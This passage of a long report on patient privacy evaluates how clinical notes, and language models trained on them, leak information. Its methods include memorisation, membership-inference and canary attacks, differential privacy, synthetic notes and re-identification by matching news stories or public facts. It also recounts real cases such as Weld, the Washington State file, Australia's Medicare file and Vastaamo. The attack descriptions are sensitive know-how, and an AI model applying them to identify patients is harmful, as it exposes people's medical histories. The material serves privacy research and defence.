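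Repetition within one patient's file is more worrying. Doctors often paste an earlier history into a new note, so the model trains on the same passage several times. Of the copied passages that were both medically revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. Ronaghi and colleagues think this practice probably makes memorisation more likely. Szep and colleagues found that repetition was a poor predictor of memorisation for names, but a pasted paragraph also repeats the context around each fact, which may make the fact easier to memorise.

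### Would de-identified notes leak as much?

Because Ronaghi and colleagues trained their model on notes with names, their results apply most directly to models that a hospital trains on its raw records. Safe Harbor would remove most of the appointment details, so a relative with the pilot's reminder could no longer use them to steer the model towards his notes. The team leaves testing the effect of de-identification to future work. It would probably help much less against someone who already had a passage from the note, since Me-LLaMA's reproduction of de-identified MIMIC notes suggests that such text can still be extracted. An acquaintance might also try "ferry pilot", which could survive de-identification, but prompts with occupation and other public facts revealed almost nothing even when the model was trained on identified notes.

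Longer training may have increased the leak. After the first pass, the model's error on new patients' notes began to rise while its error on the training notes continued to fall, a sign of overfitting. Ronaghi and colleagues tested the model after the third pass. Stopping after the first would probably have reduced the leak, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that the model would still have memorised some of the notes.

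The model had also not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Such training could make it less likely to continue a clinical note word for word, but could also make it more likely to answer a direct question about a named patient.

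## Trials of synthetic notes, rewriting and differential privacy

A trial of a privacy protection has to measure both the remaining risk and the loss of usefulness, because a method can score perfectly on either one alone, for example by deleting every word to remove the risk. Researchers have tried replacing real notes with synthetic ones, adding noise while training a model on the notes, and rewriting the notes word by word.

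### How real details get into synthetic notes

Both ways of making synthetic notes from real ones can copy a patient's details into the synthetic notes. When the prompts contain phrases from real notes, as in Sarkar and colleagues' 2024 experiment, the model can repeat a detail such as "ferry pilot" in its output. When a hospital trains a model on its notes, the model may reproduce a memorised phrase even if the prompt contains only a diagnosis.

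Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, tried to keep individual histories out of the prompts. They ran a language model on their own computers to extract facts, such as clients' needs and the services offered, from 62,901 case notes on 1,681 clients of a US agency that provides housing support. They calculated how common these facts were and how they changed between visits, then sampled invented client histories from these statistics. GPT-5.2 turned each history into notes. No synthetic client therefore corresponds to a real one, but the team also showed GPT-5.2 redacted examples from a pool of 146 real notes to convey the style, and it could have copied details from them.

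The finished corpus has 3,137 notes on 87 invented clients. A classifier trained on it to identify a client's most urgent need scored 83% as high as one trained on real notes. When GPT-5.2 wrote the training notes from one-line prompts, the figure was 51%. But the corpus captures little of the variety in real cases. Among clients with several notes, only 4.3% of the real ones had a close synthetic counterpart, whereas an equally large random sample of real clients covered 18.6%. Leaving out unusual histories may protect the people who have them, but it also makes the corpus less useful for studying such cases.

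### Looking for copies and planted sentences

Lin and colleagues found that 13 of the 210,039 different ten-word sequences in their synthetic corpus also occurred in the real notes, and that no synthetic note copied its style examples beyond the limits they had set. They also ran a nearest-neighbour test, which measures the distance from each real record to the closest synthetic one. An attacker can use this distance to infer membership if the records used to produce a corpus are closer to it than other real records are. Lin and colleagues found no detectable difference between the two groups.

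The distance between synthetic notes and training notes can be a misleading measure of privacy. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025) reports that its synthetic hospital notes were, on average, further from the training notes than real test notes were. Clumsy or inaccurate notes would also be far from the training notes, so the result may partly reflect poor quality. The paper calls the test preliminary and leaves a stricter test, using planted sentences, for future work.

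In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) used planted sentences, or canaries, to test whether synthetic film reviews and news articles reveal information about the real texts behind them. They prepared 1,000 canaries for each collection of real texts and added a random half of them, repeating each one 12 times. They then fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on the texts and canaries and had it write a synthetic collection of the same size. The attacker sees only the synthetic text and has to work out which canaries were in the training data.

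Their best attack calculates how probable each canary is from how often each pair of adjacent words occurs in the synthetic text. It compares this with the canary's average probability in synthetic text from four reference models, two of which were trained on the canary. When the canaries were ordinary sentences from the same source as the training data, the AUC was 0.74 for film reviews and 0.68 for news. An attack that searched for the synthetic texts most similar to the canary had an AUC of at most 0.60. The synthetic text almost never repeated eight words of a canary in a row, whether or not the model had been trained on it. A generator could therefore pass a check for copied text and do well on a nearest-neighbour test while its word pairs still revealed membership.

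The choice of canary also affects the result. Auditors who attack a model directly often plant strings of improbable words, because models memorise them best. With these canaries, Meeus and colleagues' attack on the model was nearly perfect, but their attack on the synthetic text got worse as the words became more random, until it did no better than guessing. The model had memorised the strings but was unlikely to generate them in a film review. For film reviews, the attack on the synthetic text worked best on canaries with an ordinary opening and an improbable ending, reaching an AUC of 0.76. The ferry pilot's discharge summary has a similar structure. It opens like any other and then describes a rare tumour.

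Releasing synthetic text was still much safer than releasing the model. A canary had to appear in the training data 8 to 16 times as often to be as exposed through the text as through the model. The experiment did not include clinical notes, in which one patient's details may recur because doctors copy passages from earlier notes.

### Tests that an unsafe generator could pass

Developers of synthetic records often report a membership test, but the procedures differ widely. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, compared the tests published for four generators of coded records. PromptEHR's developers trained a classifier on the predictions of a shadow model. HALO's developers used both the model's probabilities and the distance to the generated records, and classified the closest half of the candidates as members. CEHR-GPT's developers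 discarded the order of events before measuring distance, while RawMed's compared records position by position.

The last two choices could hide a leak. If a generator copies all 200 events in the pilot's record but inserts an extra event at the start, every copied event moves one place later, and a position-by-position comparison may find hardly any matches. A test that ignores order would detect the copy, but could not distinguish it from the record of another patient who had the same events in a different order. All four tests also measure overall accuracy or AUC, so they could miss a few memorised patients.

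Stibbe and colleagues propose a test for memorisation in which medical knowledge cannot help the model. They randomly add label A or B to the end of each patient's record, train the model, and check which label it predicts for each patient. The score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that the model rates both labels equally likely. In a model they deliberately overtrained on 1,000 MIMIC-IV patients, the average score was 0.97 for those patients and −0.002 for 28,560 others. Given enough of a training patient's record, the model could also continue it almost perfectly.

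Any adequate test should detect a leak in this model. Stibbe and colleagues did not run the four published tests on it, so they have not shown that those tests would miss a leak or that the four generators are unsafe. Their own test has not yet been tried on a normally trained model.

### Mistaking machine-written text for training data

The results of some membership tests depend on whether a machine wrote the text. In *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025) attacked GPT-Neo, a language model whose training data are public. When members and non-members were both human-written Wikipedia text, an attack based on the model's loss had an AUC of 0.66. When they replaced the non-members with text by Llama 3.1, the AUC fell to 0.20, meaning that the attack usually ranked the machine-written text as more likely to be training data than the real training data.

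This happens because language models generate text by choosing probable words, so other models have a low loss on that text. A hospital that tested its model with real notes as members and synthetic notes as non-members could therefore get a reassuring score even if the model leaks. If it trained a model on synthetic notes and used real notes as non-members, the same effect could make the model appear to leak when it doesn't. Sarkar and colleagues' 2024 test avoided both errors because the attacker examined only real notes.

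### Training with clipped gradients and noise

Differentially private training limits what a model can learn from any one record. At each step of ordinary training, the developer calculates how to adjust the model's internal values so that it predicts a small batch of notes better. The adjustment calculated from one note is that note's gradient, and it tends to be large for an unusual note. The private version, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, works as follows:

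1. Draw a random batch of B notes and calculate a separate gradient gᵢ for each.
2. Clip any gradient longer than a fixed limit C by scaling it down to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise in proportion to C, and divide by B.
4. Adjust the model by the result and add the privacy cost of this step to a running total of ε.

The adjustment is therefore proportional to

(1/B) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise],

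where ‖gᵢ‖ is the length of the gradient. Suppose C is 1, the ferry pilot's note has a gradient of length 5, and a routine appendicitis note has one of length 0.8. Clipping shrinks the pilot's gradient to a fifth and leaves the other unchanged. The pilot's note can now change the sum by at most 1, which the noise can hide. But the model also loses most of what it could have learned from his rare tumour.

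The developer chooses the noise so that the total ε is within the planned limit when training ends. The hospital can then generate any number of notes without weakening the guarantee, as long as the prompts contain no information from patients' notes.

Differentially private training can prevent memorisation even when the formal limit is loose. *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models* (Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yue and colleagues on online business reviews. A model trained normally reproduced four of five planted secrets. A model trained with ε = 4 reproduced none, even though some secrets occurred 100 times in its training data.

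### Which patients the noise protects

In *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training on real records, including 604 hospital discharge summaries. They looked separately at patients who might be especially exposed. For each setting, they generated 100 synthetic collections, about half from training data that included a target record. The attacker used 32 measures of how closely the synthetic text matched the target.

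These are the highest AUCs for discharge summaries from a fine-tuned Llama model:

| Target patients | No differential privacy | ε = 4 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with unusual text | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| At least eight of the recorded conditions | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Without differential privacy, and at a false positive rate of 5%, the attack found 28% of patients with many conditions and 14% of those whose summaries merely had unusual text. An audit that selected vulnerable patients only by the wording of their summaries would have missed most of this risk.

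Sun and colleagues conclude that some leakage persists at every ε they tested, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that differential privacy helps. They report whichever of the 32 measures worked best in hindsight. With only about 50 members and 50 non-members, chance alone typically moves an AUC by about 0.05, so the best of 32 would probably exceed 0.5 even if nothing leaked. The fall from 0.77 to 0.56 is too large to explain this way.

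They also report that a tenth of the records accounted for roughly 40% of the remaining leakage across their four collections. Chance can produce a similar pattern. If the scores were random noise around zero, the top tenth would hold about 44% of the positive total. The most exposed records differed from one generator to another, and no feature of a record predicted its exposure. A hospital could not identify the vulnerable patients beforehand and remove them, so it would have to test each release separately.

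### Identifiers in notes from privately trained models

In their own experiment, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) found that notes from privately trained models can still contain protected health information. They fine-tuned three models on the 1,304 notes of the 2014 i2b2 collection, in which the identifiers are invented. They prompted each model with key phrases from a real note, with the known identifiers removed, and checked whether the output contained any identifier from that note. The table shows the number of notes for which it did, averaged over three runs with the shorter of two prompt lengths.

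| Model | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 27 | 32 | 30 | 29 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 13 | 16 | 19 | 25 |
| GPT-2 Large | 15 | 20 | 28 | 49 |

Training with differential privacy cut the number by more than two thirds for GPT-2 but barely changed it for Llama 3.1. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that the synthetic notes do not meet HIPAA's standard for de-identification.

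This is consistent with the formal guarantee, which only limits how much the output can depend on one record. In one example, the original note said the patient worked at "Alaska Air". The filter left "continues to work at Alaska" in the prompt, and the model wrote "Alaska Airlines". A model that had never trained on the note might have made the same guess. The team did not give the same prompts to models without fine-tuning, so it is unclear how many of the 27 affected notes contained only guesses.

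The guarantee also doesn't cover the prompts, because they came from the patients' own notes, and noise added during training can't hide what the developer later puts in a prompt. When the team did not remove identifiers from the prompts, the number of affected notes for Llama 3.1 rose to between 273 and 293, with no consistent effect of ε. Even a perfect filter for listed identifiers could leave "ferry pilot" in a prompt.

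Sarkar and colleagues' main explanation is different: the training hides whether a whole note was included, while their test counts single words. This explanation is only partial, because the formal bound covers every output, including one with a particular name in it, apart from the small allowance δ. If a model trained without the note would almost never write a name, then at ε = 1 a model trained with the note should also almost never write it.

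The settings also made the guarantee weaker for patients than ε = 1 suggests. The guarantee applied to single notes, but the collection has more than four notes per patient on average, so the corresponding ε for a typical patient is above 4. The team set δ to 1 divided by the number of notes, which is large enough that a procedure that published one randomly chosen note in full would also satisfy it.

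The loss of usefulness depended on the model. With differential privacy at ε = 1, GPT-2's notes included 5% of the key phrases from the prompt, compared with 24% without it. Llama 3.1's notes included 22% with differential privacy and 19% without it. But these scores measure only overlap with the prompt. No clinician read the notes, and the team did not test them on a clinical task.

### Rewriting notes word by word

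Differential privacy can also apply directly to text. In one method, called metric differential privacy, software turns each word into a vector, adds random noise, and replaces the word with whichever one is closest to the new position. If M is the procedure and d(w, w′) is the distance between two words, then for any replacement v,

Pr[M(w) = v] ≤ e^(ε × d(w, w′)) × Pr[M(w′) = v].

Words with similar meanings are therefore hard to tell apart after the change. "Ferry" might become "boat" with a little noise, or "kidney" with a lot. This ε cannot be compared with the ε of private training, because it applies to one word and depends on how the software measures distance. The guarantee for a whole note is much weaker, since an attacker can combine evidence from hundreds of words.

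Miranda, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*, tested this method and a related one, RANTEXT, on 102 intensive-care notes from the Netherlands. They also tested redacting the notes with a language model or a name-tagging model before adding noise. To measure usefulness, they trained one classifier to tell drugs from disorders and another to identify how a drug and a disorder were related, for example whether the disorder was a side effect of the drug. Each row with noise shows the best result across both methods and all values of ε.

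| Treatment of the notes | Drugs and disorders (F1) | Relations between them (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Redaction by a name-tagging model | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Redaction by a language model | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Noise only | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Redaction by a language model, then noise | 0.45 | 0.33 |

These best results required an ε of 512 or 1,024, which makes the formal guarantee practically meaningless. At ε = 8, the score for drugs and disorders was below 0.2 for every combination, and too few relations remained to train the second classifier. Many settings produced the same score, 0.185, which suggests that the classifier had learned to give one answer every time.

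Noise alone also left many identifiers in place, up to 76% with RANTEXT at high ε. Only redaction by a language model followed by noise kept the figure below 10%. The model in that combination, DeepSeek-70B, missed 380 of 879 identifiers when used alone, so the noise apparently removed many of those it missed. But the noise also damaged medical words. Miranda and colleagues warn that counting the remaining identifiers is not a formal measure of privacy.

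### Recovering information by meaning

An attacker can sometimes find a record without matching any of its wording. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, tested this on the patient descriptions in MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams. The attacker knows three facts about a patient, worded differently from the record. Software converts the facts and the protected records into vectors and picks the record that matches most of the facts in meaning. For example, "steers boats for a living" could lead to "ferry pilot". A language model then judges how much of the original description the attacker can learn from the chosen record.

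| Protection | Original information recovered | Accuracy on the exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 69% |
| Microsoft's Azure tool for removing identifiers | 74% | 67% |
| Repeated anonymisation by GPT-4o | 47% | 62% |
| Synthetic text from fine-tuned GPT-2 | 48% | 61% |
| The same with differential privacy, ε = 1,024 | 10% | 42% |
| Description removed entirely | – | 44% |

The 74% makes the Azure tool look worse than it is, because it includes symptoms and test results that such tools are meant to preserve. MedQA's patients are also exam cases, which contain few names or addresses to remove. A better measure of re-identification is the share of records the attacker correctly matched, which was 92% without protection and 79% after the Azure tool. When the attacker knew the first three facts in a description, which often include age, sex and main complaint, the match rate after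 the Azure tool was 62%. An acquaintance could know those facts, although in this test the patient was always in the dataset.

A common way to evaluate anonymised text is to compare its wording with the original's. On this measure, where 1 is complete privacy, the untouched descriptions scored 0.71 and those redacted by the Azure tool scored 0.73. The scores were so close partly because the attacker's facts were worded differently from the records.

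Differential privacy stopped the attack, even with an ε far too large to give a meaningful guarantee. The attacker recovered less than the 20% that could be inferred from the three known facts alone. But the protected descriptions didn't help the evaluating model answer the exam questions, and it did slightly better without them. Xin and colleagues used GPT-2, and Sarkar and colleagues' results suggest that a larger model would lose less utility.

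### Five protections against three threats

The table combines these results with those of the earlier experiments. "No test" means nobody appears to have published a test on real clinical notes. To test restricted access, approved users would have to attempt an attack under the normal controls.

| Protection | Re-identification | Membership inference | Attribute disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Heavy masking cut correct matches to a hospital's patient list from about 90% to 9% | Attack on a classifier trained on redacted notes still had an advantage of up to 0.47 | Models predicted a patient's borough nearly as well from redacted notes (AUC 0.78) as from full ones (0.83) |
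| Surrogates | Readers picked out 27% of the real identifiers left in notes; an attacker using a trained program found 68% | Almost no effect on an attack on ClinicalBERT (AUC 0.87 instead of 0.88) | No test of whether surrogates reduce it |
| Synthetic notes | No test; researchers have only counted identifiers that reappear | Little protection when each note retold a real one (advantage 0.32 to 0.35 instead of 0.37) | No test; attackers recovered 48% of the information in exam cases |
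| Differential privacy | No test; researchers have only counted identifiers that remain or reappear | AUC for patients with many conditions fell from 0.77 to 0.56 in synthetic discharge summaries | No test; attackers recovered 10% of the information in exam cases |
| Restricted access | No test; estimates multiply assumed probabilities | No test | No test |

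## The record of real releases, breaches and lawsuits

Governments have released large files of patient records, and researchers and journalists have identified some of the people in them. The best-known cases all involve coded records, with columns for items such as age, postal code and diagnosis, rather than clinical notes. These cases show what kinds of knowledge people can use to identify a patient, but their success rates do not apply directly to free text.

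### Governor Weld's hospital record

Sweeney found the hospital record of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, using his birth date, sex and postal code, which she checked against the Cambridge voter list. Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, argues that this was an unusually easy case. The list had 54,805 names, about 55% of the city's residents, so an unlisted man could have shared all three details with Weld. About 174 men of Weld's age lived in his postal area, and Barth-Jones estimates a 62% chance that none of the others shared his birthday.

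That figure is too low for someone who has the list, because they can already rule out the other men on it. Barth-Jones estimated that about 35% of the city's adults were missing from the list. If the same share of men Weld's age was missing, that leaves about 61 men, and the chance that none of them had his birthday is (364/365)⁶¹, about 85%.

Barth-Jones's stronger argument is that Sweeney did not need the list. Weld had collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996. Local television showed the footage repeatedly, and newspapers reported which hospital he went to, the tests he had and the diagnosis of influenza. Anyone with the file could have looked for that stay. Weld was also almost certain to be in the data, because he was a state employee known to have been in hospital. If a person is certain to be in a file and only one record fits him, that record is his, even if many similar people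 live nearby.

An acquaintance, such as the ferry pilot's old crewmate, often has these advantages, but a stranger who picks a target at random has none of them. Weld's case is therefore a better guide to what a former colleague could do with a file of notes than to what a stranger could do with a voter list.

### News stories and state hospital files

The Weld case influenced HIPAA, whose Safe Harbor rule now requires the removal of full birth dates and five-digit postal codes. But HIPAA does not cover state governments that collect hospital data. Washington State charged $50 for a file of the state's 648,384 hospital stays in 2011. Sweeney's *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* tested whether newspaper stories could be used to identify the patients in these records.

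Most of the stories were about road accidents and assaults. They typically gave the patient's name, age and home town, the hospital, and the date. Sweeney looked people up in online public records to get their birth dates and postal codes, and translated each incident into likely diagnosis codes. A program then searched the file for a record that matched every available detail. If it found none, it tried again without one or two of them.

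Of 81 people whose stays should have been in the file, 35 (43%) matched exactly one record. A reporter tried to contact 14 of the 35 and reached eight, all of whom confirmed the match. Most of the patients had been in road accidents, but ten of the 35 records also mentioned matters such as venereal disease or drug dependency. Sweeney gave five harder cases to a temporary worker with no technical training, who found the right record for all five in two working days.

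Some states believed that Washington's file was unusually exposed because it gave ages in months. In *Risks to Patient Privacy*, Yoo, Thaler and colleagues repeated the test on files from Maine and Vermont, which did not give ages in months. They then removed more details to meet the Safe Harbor standard and ran the test again.

| State | People in news stories | Matched to one record | Matched after Safe Harbor redaction |
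|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 81 | 35 (43%) | Not tested |
| Maine | 244 | 69 (28%) | 8 (3%) |
| Vermont | 47 | 16 (34%) | 5 (11%) |

Safe Harbor reduced the matches but did not eliminate them, because it leaves age, sex and diagnosis in the data. The same kind of attack could work on notes, since a discharge summary often describes an accident in more detail than a diagnosis code does. However, the percentages apply only to the few patients whose hospital stays made the news.

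Washington State responded by restricting the detailed file to applicants who pass a review. Before Sweeney's test, 30 states were sharing hospital data with less protection than HIPAA requires. According to Yoo and colleagues, 28 of them changed nothing afterwards.

### Australia's Medicare file

On 1 August 2016, Australia's Department of Health published online the subsidised prescriptions and 30 years of medical bills of about one in ten Australians. It had encrypted patients' and doctors' identity numbers, reduced birth dates to years, grouped places into four large regions, removed very rare items and shifted each patient's dates by up to 14 days. People downloaded the file about 1,500 times in a month, according to *Publication of MBS/PBS data* (2018), a report by the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC).

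The department withdrew the file on 8 September, the day it learned that three researchers at the University of Melbourne had broken the encryption of the doctors' numbers. The researchers then showed that they could identify patients without breaking any encryption. *Health Data in an Open World* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2017) describes how they collected facts about well-known Australians, such as their children's birthdays or the date of an operation, from Wikipedia and news stories, and searched the file for matching records.

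The team's 43 searches produced seven unique matches, of which it thinks three or four were right. The file covered only one person in ten, so only about four of the 43 people should have been in it, and the attack may have found most of them. A unique match can also mislead. The team was fairly confident that it had found a senator whose tuberculosis was public knowledge, until national statistics showed that four people of about his age in his state had been tested in the same period, and the man in the file turned out to be someone else.

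Ordinary events were often enough to single someone out. Over 55,000 mothers in the file had a pattern of childbirth dates that no other woman shared, even after allowing for the shifted dates. Shifting the dates by up to 90 days would still have left more than 9,000 of them unique, and would have made the data unusable for many studies of pregnancy.

The OAIC found that the department had failed to protect doctors' personal information, but decided that patients were not legally "reasonably identifiable". *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019) disputes this, because the Melbourne team had already identified several patients with confidence.

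### Six published attacks and a rate of 0.00013

Ford and colleagues find the record reassuring. They cite a review that found only six published attacks on health data, none of them on clinical text. The data holder had followed a recognised de-identification standard in only one of the six, and that attack had a success rate of 0.013%. They also know of no report that anyone has re-identified or harmed a patient through MIMIC-III, which researchers have been able to download for years, or through the sharing of health data in the United Kingdom.

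The literature search for *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) ended in October 2010, before the attacks on the Washington, Maine, Vermont and Australian files and long before anyone could use a language model to read notes. The attacks on health data that could be measured re-identified an average of 34% of records (95% confidence interval 0% to 74%). Small studies raised this average, including a court case in which Sweeney named 18 of 20 cancer patients. Most of the data also contained details that Safe Harbor would have removed.

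El Emam and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to judge how well de-identification works. In a later *Correction*, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) disclosed their professional ties to the field more fully, stating that all four do consulting work on de-identification and that El Emam founded Privacy Analytics, a de-identification company.

The rate of 0.00013, or 0.013%, comes from a study for HHS that correctly identified two people in 15,000 records. With only two successes, the true rate could plausibly range from 0.002% to 0.05%. Sweeney objects that the researchers in effect repeated her attack on Weld's record after Safe Harbor had removed the birth dates and postal codes it depended on. They did not try other approaches, such as searching for people in the news.

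The 3% for Maine is a share of the people in news stories, while the 0.013% is a share of all the records in a file, so the two figures don't conflict. Eight matches among the 105,808 records in the Maine file come to 0.008%, which is lower than the rate in the HHS study. A file can therefore be safe for nearly everyone in it and still expose one in 30 of the people whose accidents made the news. An average over the whole file understates the risk to the ferry pilot if the island's newspaper covered his operation.

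### Why few cases come to light

Most known attackers wanted to publicize what they had done. Researchers carried out 11 of the 14 attacks in El Emam and colleagues' review as demonstrations, though the review also covered other kinds of data. Journalists also publish their results. In their study of reports of suspected drug reactions, El Emam and colleagues describe how a Canadian broadcaster obtained Health Canada's database of these reports, matched one death to the obituary of a 26-year-old woman, contacted her family and used her case in a story about the drug. The public would probably never have heard of the match without the broadcast.

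An employer, insurer or blackmailer who re-identifies a patient has good reason to keep quiet about it. El Emam and colleagues repeat an anecdote about a banker who used details from loan applications to find borrowers in a cancer registry. Culnane and colleagues point out that an Australian health insurer could have added up each customer's medical bills for a year and looked for the same total in the Medicare file. For 2014, nearly 900,000 of the 2.1 million patients with records had a total of government payments that was unique in the file. Culnane and colleagues think such a breach might never be reported.

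Researchers who find a weakness may also be unable to disclose it. Yoo and colleagues note that many states make buyers of hospital data promise not to re-identify anyone, so a buyer who reports a successful test admits to breaking the agreement. In the court case about cancer patients, the judge sealed Sweeney's method. More than 20 academic publications rejected her work on the Weld case and related analyses. Unsuccessful attacks may also go unpublished because editors find them dull, so the published cases do not show how often attacks succeed.

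Patients have little chance of noticing that their data has been misused. If a ferry pilot loses his job because his employer found his HIV status in a hospital's dataset, he may never learn the reason. Membership inference and attribute disclosure are even harder to notice than re-identification, because the attacker need not match a record to a name. Someone who tests whether an HIV clinic's model was trained on the pilot's letter leaves no trace in the clinic's systems if the test runs on a private computer.

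The lack of public reports is therefore weak evidence about how often such attacks happen. Suppose attackers have secretly re-identified ten patients from a dataset. If each case has a 1% chance of becoming public, there is a 90% chance that none will. If each has a 50% chance, the chance that none will is 0.1%. The Australian case suggests that the lower chance of disclosure is more realistic. When the Department of Health settled the matter in 2018, it told the OAIC that no patient or doctor had complained, even though people had downloaded the file about 1,500 times and researchers had publicly shown that it was unsafe.

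Ford and colleagues also cite a study of more than 90 million US health records that hackers stole or organisations leaked between 2019 and 2021. The study found no instance of re-identification or harm. Most of the records came from hospitals' internal servers or emails, not from de-identified research datasets, so many probably still had names on them. A search that found no harm even from these breaches would probably also miss harm from de-identified notes.

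The lack of reports is evidence against harm that many patients would notice. If someone had published the names of thousands of MIMIC patients or tried to blackmail them, the news would probably have spread.

### Notes given to Google

The best-known lawsuit over de-identified notes ended before any court examined whether anyone could identify the patients. In 2017, the University of Chicago and its medical centre began a research partnership with Google to predict readmissions and other medical events. They gave Google the de-identified records of every adult treated at the hospital from January 2010 to June 2016, according to the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. In return, the university received a perpetual licence to use the resulting models, according to the law firm Metaverse Law.

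Matt Dinerstein, an inpatient in 2015, sued the University of Chicago, its medical center and Google in 2019. His complaint said the records were not truly de-identified because they contained "detailed datestamps and copious free-text notes" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Update from LitLand*, 2019). If records keep exact dates, someone who knows when a patient went to hospital may need the dates of only a few visits to single out that patient's file.

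According to *The Risks of De-Identified Health Data Sharing*, Dinerstein did not claim that Google had identified anyone or that the transfer had caused tangible harm. The district court dismissed the case in September 2020. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in July 2023 because Dinerstein lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim (Illinois State Bar Association, *Dinerstein v. Google*, 2023). Bloomberg Law's *Google's AI Health Predictions Project Beats Privacy Challenge* (2023) attributes the appeals ruling to the removal of identifying details from the records.

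The outcome is therefore not evidence that the notes were safe. It does show how hard it is for a patient to prove harm in court when he cannot find out what a company has done with his notes.

### The theft of therapy records at Vastaamo

The records stolen in the data breach at Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy centre, identified the patients, so the thief could use what they had told their therapists for extortion without having to re-identify anyone. In July 2026, Finland's Supreme Court refused Aleksanteri Kivimäki leave to appeal, leaving his prison sentence for the breach in place, according to Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026).

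Victims of the Vastaamo breach can receive between €1,000 and €2,000 for their suffering, depending on how sensitive their therapy information was (Piiroinen, *Vastaamo-uhrien korvausten maksimi 2 000 euroon*, 2026). The Insurance Court set these amounts and increased the compensation of 11 victims in June 2026 (Kaleva, *Vakuutusoikeus korotti yli kymmenen Vastaamo-uhrin kärsimyskorvauksia*, 2026). The amounts differ because two patients in the same breach can suffer very different harm, depending on what their records contain.

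The Vastaamo breach is evidence of the damage that follows once a name and a note come together, not of how easily someone could identify patients in de-identified notes. De-identification would have made the stolen records much less useful for extortion, because a blackmailer has to know whom to threaten. But a clinic needs names to treat its patients, so its working records will always be a more attractive target than a de-identified research copy.

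### How CRIS protects notes

In Britain, researchers usually work on de-identified notes inside secure data environments. The South London and Maudsley mental health trust, which serves an area of about 1.3 million people, developed one of the oldest, Clinical Record Interactive Search (CRIS), in 2007 and 2008. CRIS follows the "Five Safes", a set of principles that British health research adopted from the Office for National Statistics. Ford and colleagues describe how these principles work.

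**Safe data** means that researchers see only the de-identified records their project needs. The CRIS software looks up each patient's name in the trust's record system and removes it from that patient's notes, with a recall and precision of 98%. Looking up the name helps the software catch unusual surnames, which software without that information often misses.

**Safe projects** means that someone reviews every proposed use. At CRIS, a patient-led committee does this and reports to the trust's Caldicott Guardian, the senior person responsible for keeping patients' information confidential. Researchers who want to develop language software must also state how much text they need and why, which methods they will use, and how long they will keep the data.

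**Safe people** means researchers complete training and gain accreditation before they get access. In a typical secure environment, the researcher and their employer both sign an agreement, and the operator can withdraw access at any time. Researchers usually have to report any identifier they come across so that staff can correct the software.

**Safe settings** means the data stay on a controlled system, which at CRIS is behind the same firewall as the original patient records. **Safe outputs** means staff check results for identifying details before anything leaves that system.

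Akrivia Health, a company that runs a similar platform for 20 English mental health trusts, usually restricts access further. Its staff use the de-identified text to build extraction software, and most users see only the structured results. A researcher who receives only a count of patients with a given symptom cannot recognise the ferry pilot from it.

A ban on outside data would have stopped automated matching like Sweeney's in Washington, but it would not have stopped a researcher from recognising a patient they knew. Ford and colleagues, some of whom work for the South London trust or Akrivia, know of no such case in Britain, but an approved reader who recognised a neighbour could keep it secret. The record of these environments is good evidence that large-scale matching has not occurred, but weak evidence about whether individual researchers have recognised patients.

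### Open files and released models

Ford and colleagues assumed that hardly any attacker could get into the secure environment, so their "very low" estimate does not apply to notes or models released outside such an environment. The table shows which of the five protections remain after other kinds of release.

| Protection | Secure data environment | MIMIC's notes | Open file | Openly released model |
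|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | De-identified, limited to the project | De-identified, full collection | De-identified | Depends on the training notes |
| Projects | Committee reviews each one | Signed limits on use | Any purpose | Any purpose |
| People | Accredited researchers | Credentialed researchers | Anyone | Anyone |
| Settings | Operator's own system | Researcher's own computer | Any computer | Any computer |
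| Outputs | Staff check results | No check by the custodian | No check | No check |

MIMIC's record does not show that an open file would be safe either, because people must apply for access to MIMIC under their real names. Someone who intends to blackmail patients is unlikely to do that. An open file would also reach neighbours, employers and journalists, who may know some of the patients but would seldom have a reason to apply for MIMIC.

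After Australia withdrew its Medicare file, the Department of Health restricted the data to approved research organisations and began to assess requests against the Five Safes. It could not recall the copies that people had already downloaded.

Releasing a model can undo the protection even if the notes never leave the secure environment. Suppose a researcher trains a language model on notes inside CRIS and asks to publish it. Staff can check a table for small groups of patients by reading it, but they cannot tell whether a model has memorised the ferry pilot's history by reading its billions of parameters. They would have to attack the model themselves before release, because afterwards the operator could not log other people's attempts or withdraw their access.

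## What patients and the law accept as risk

Experiments can show how often an attack succeeds, but they can't determine what success rate is acceptable. Researchers have asked patients and the public what risk they would accept, and lawmakers have set tests such as a "very small" risk of identification, but neither the public nor lawmakers have settled on a number.

### A citizens' jury on sharing free text

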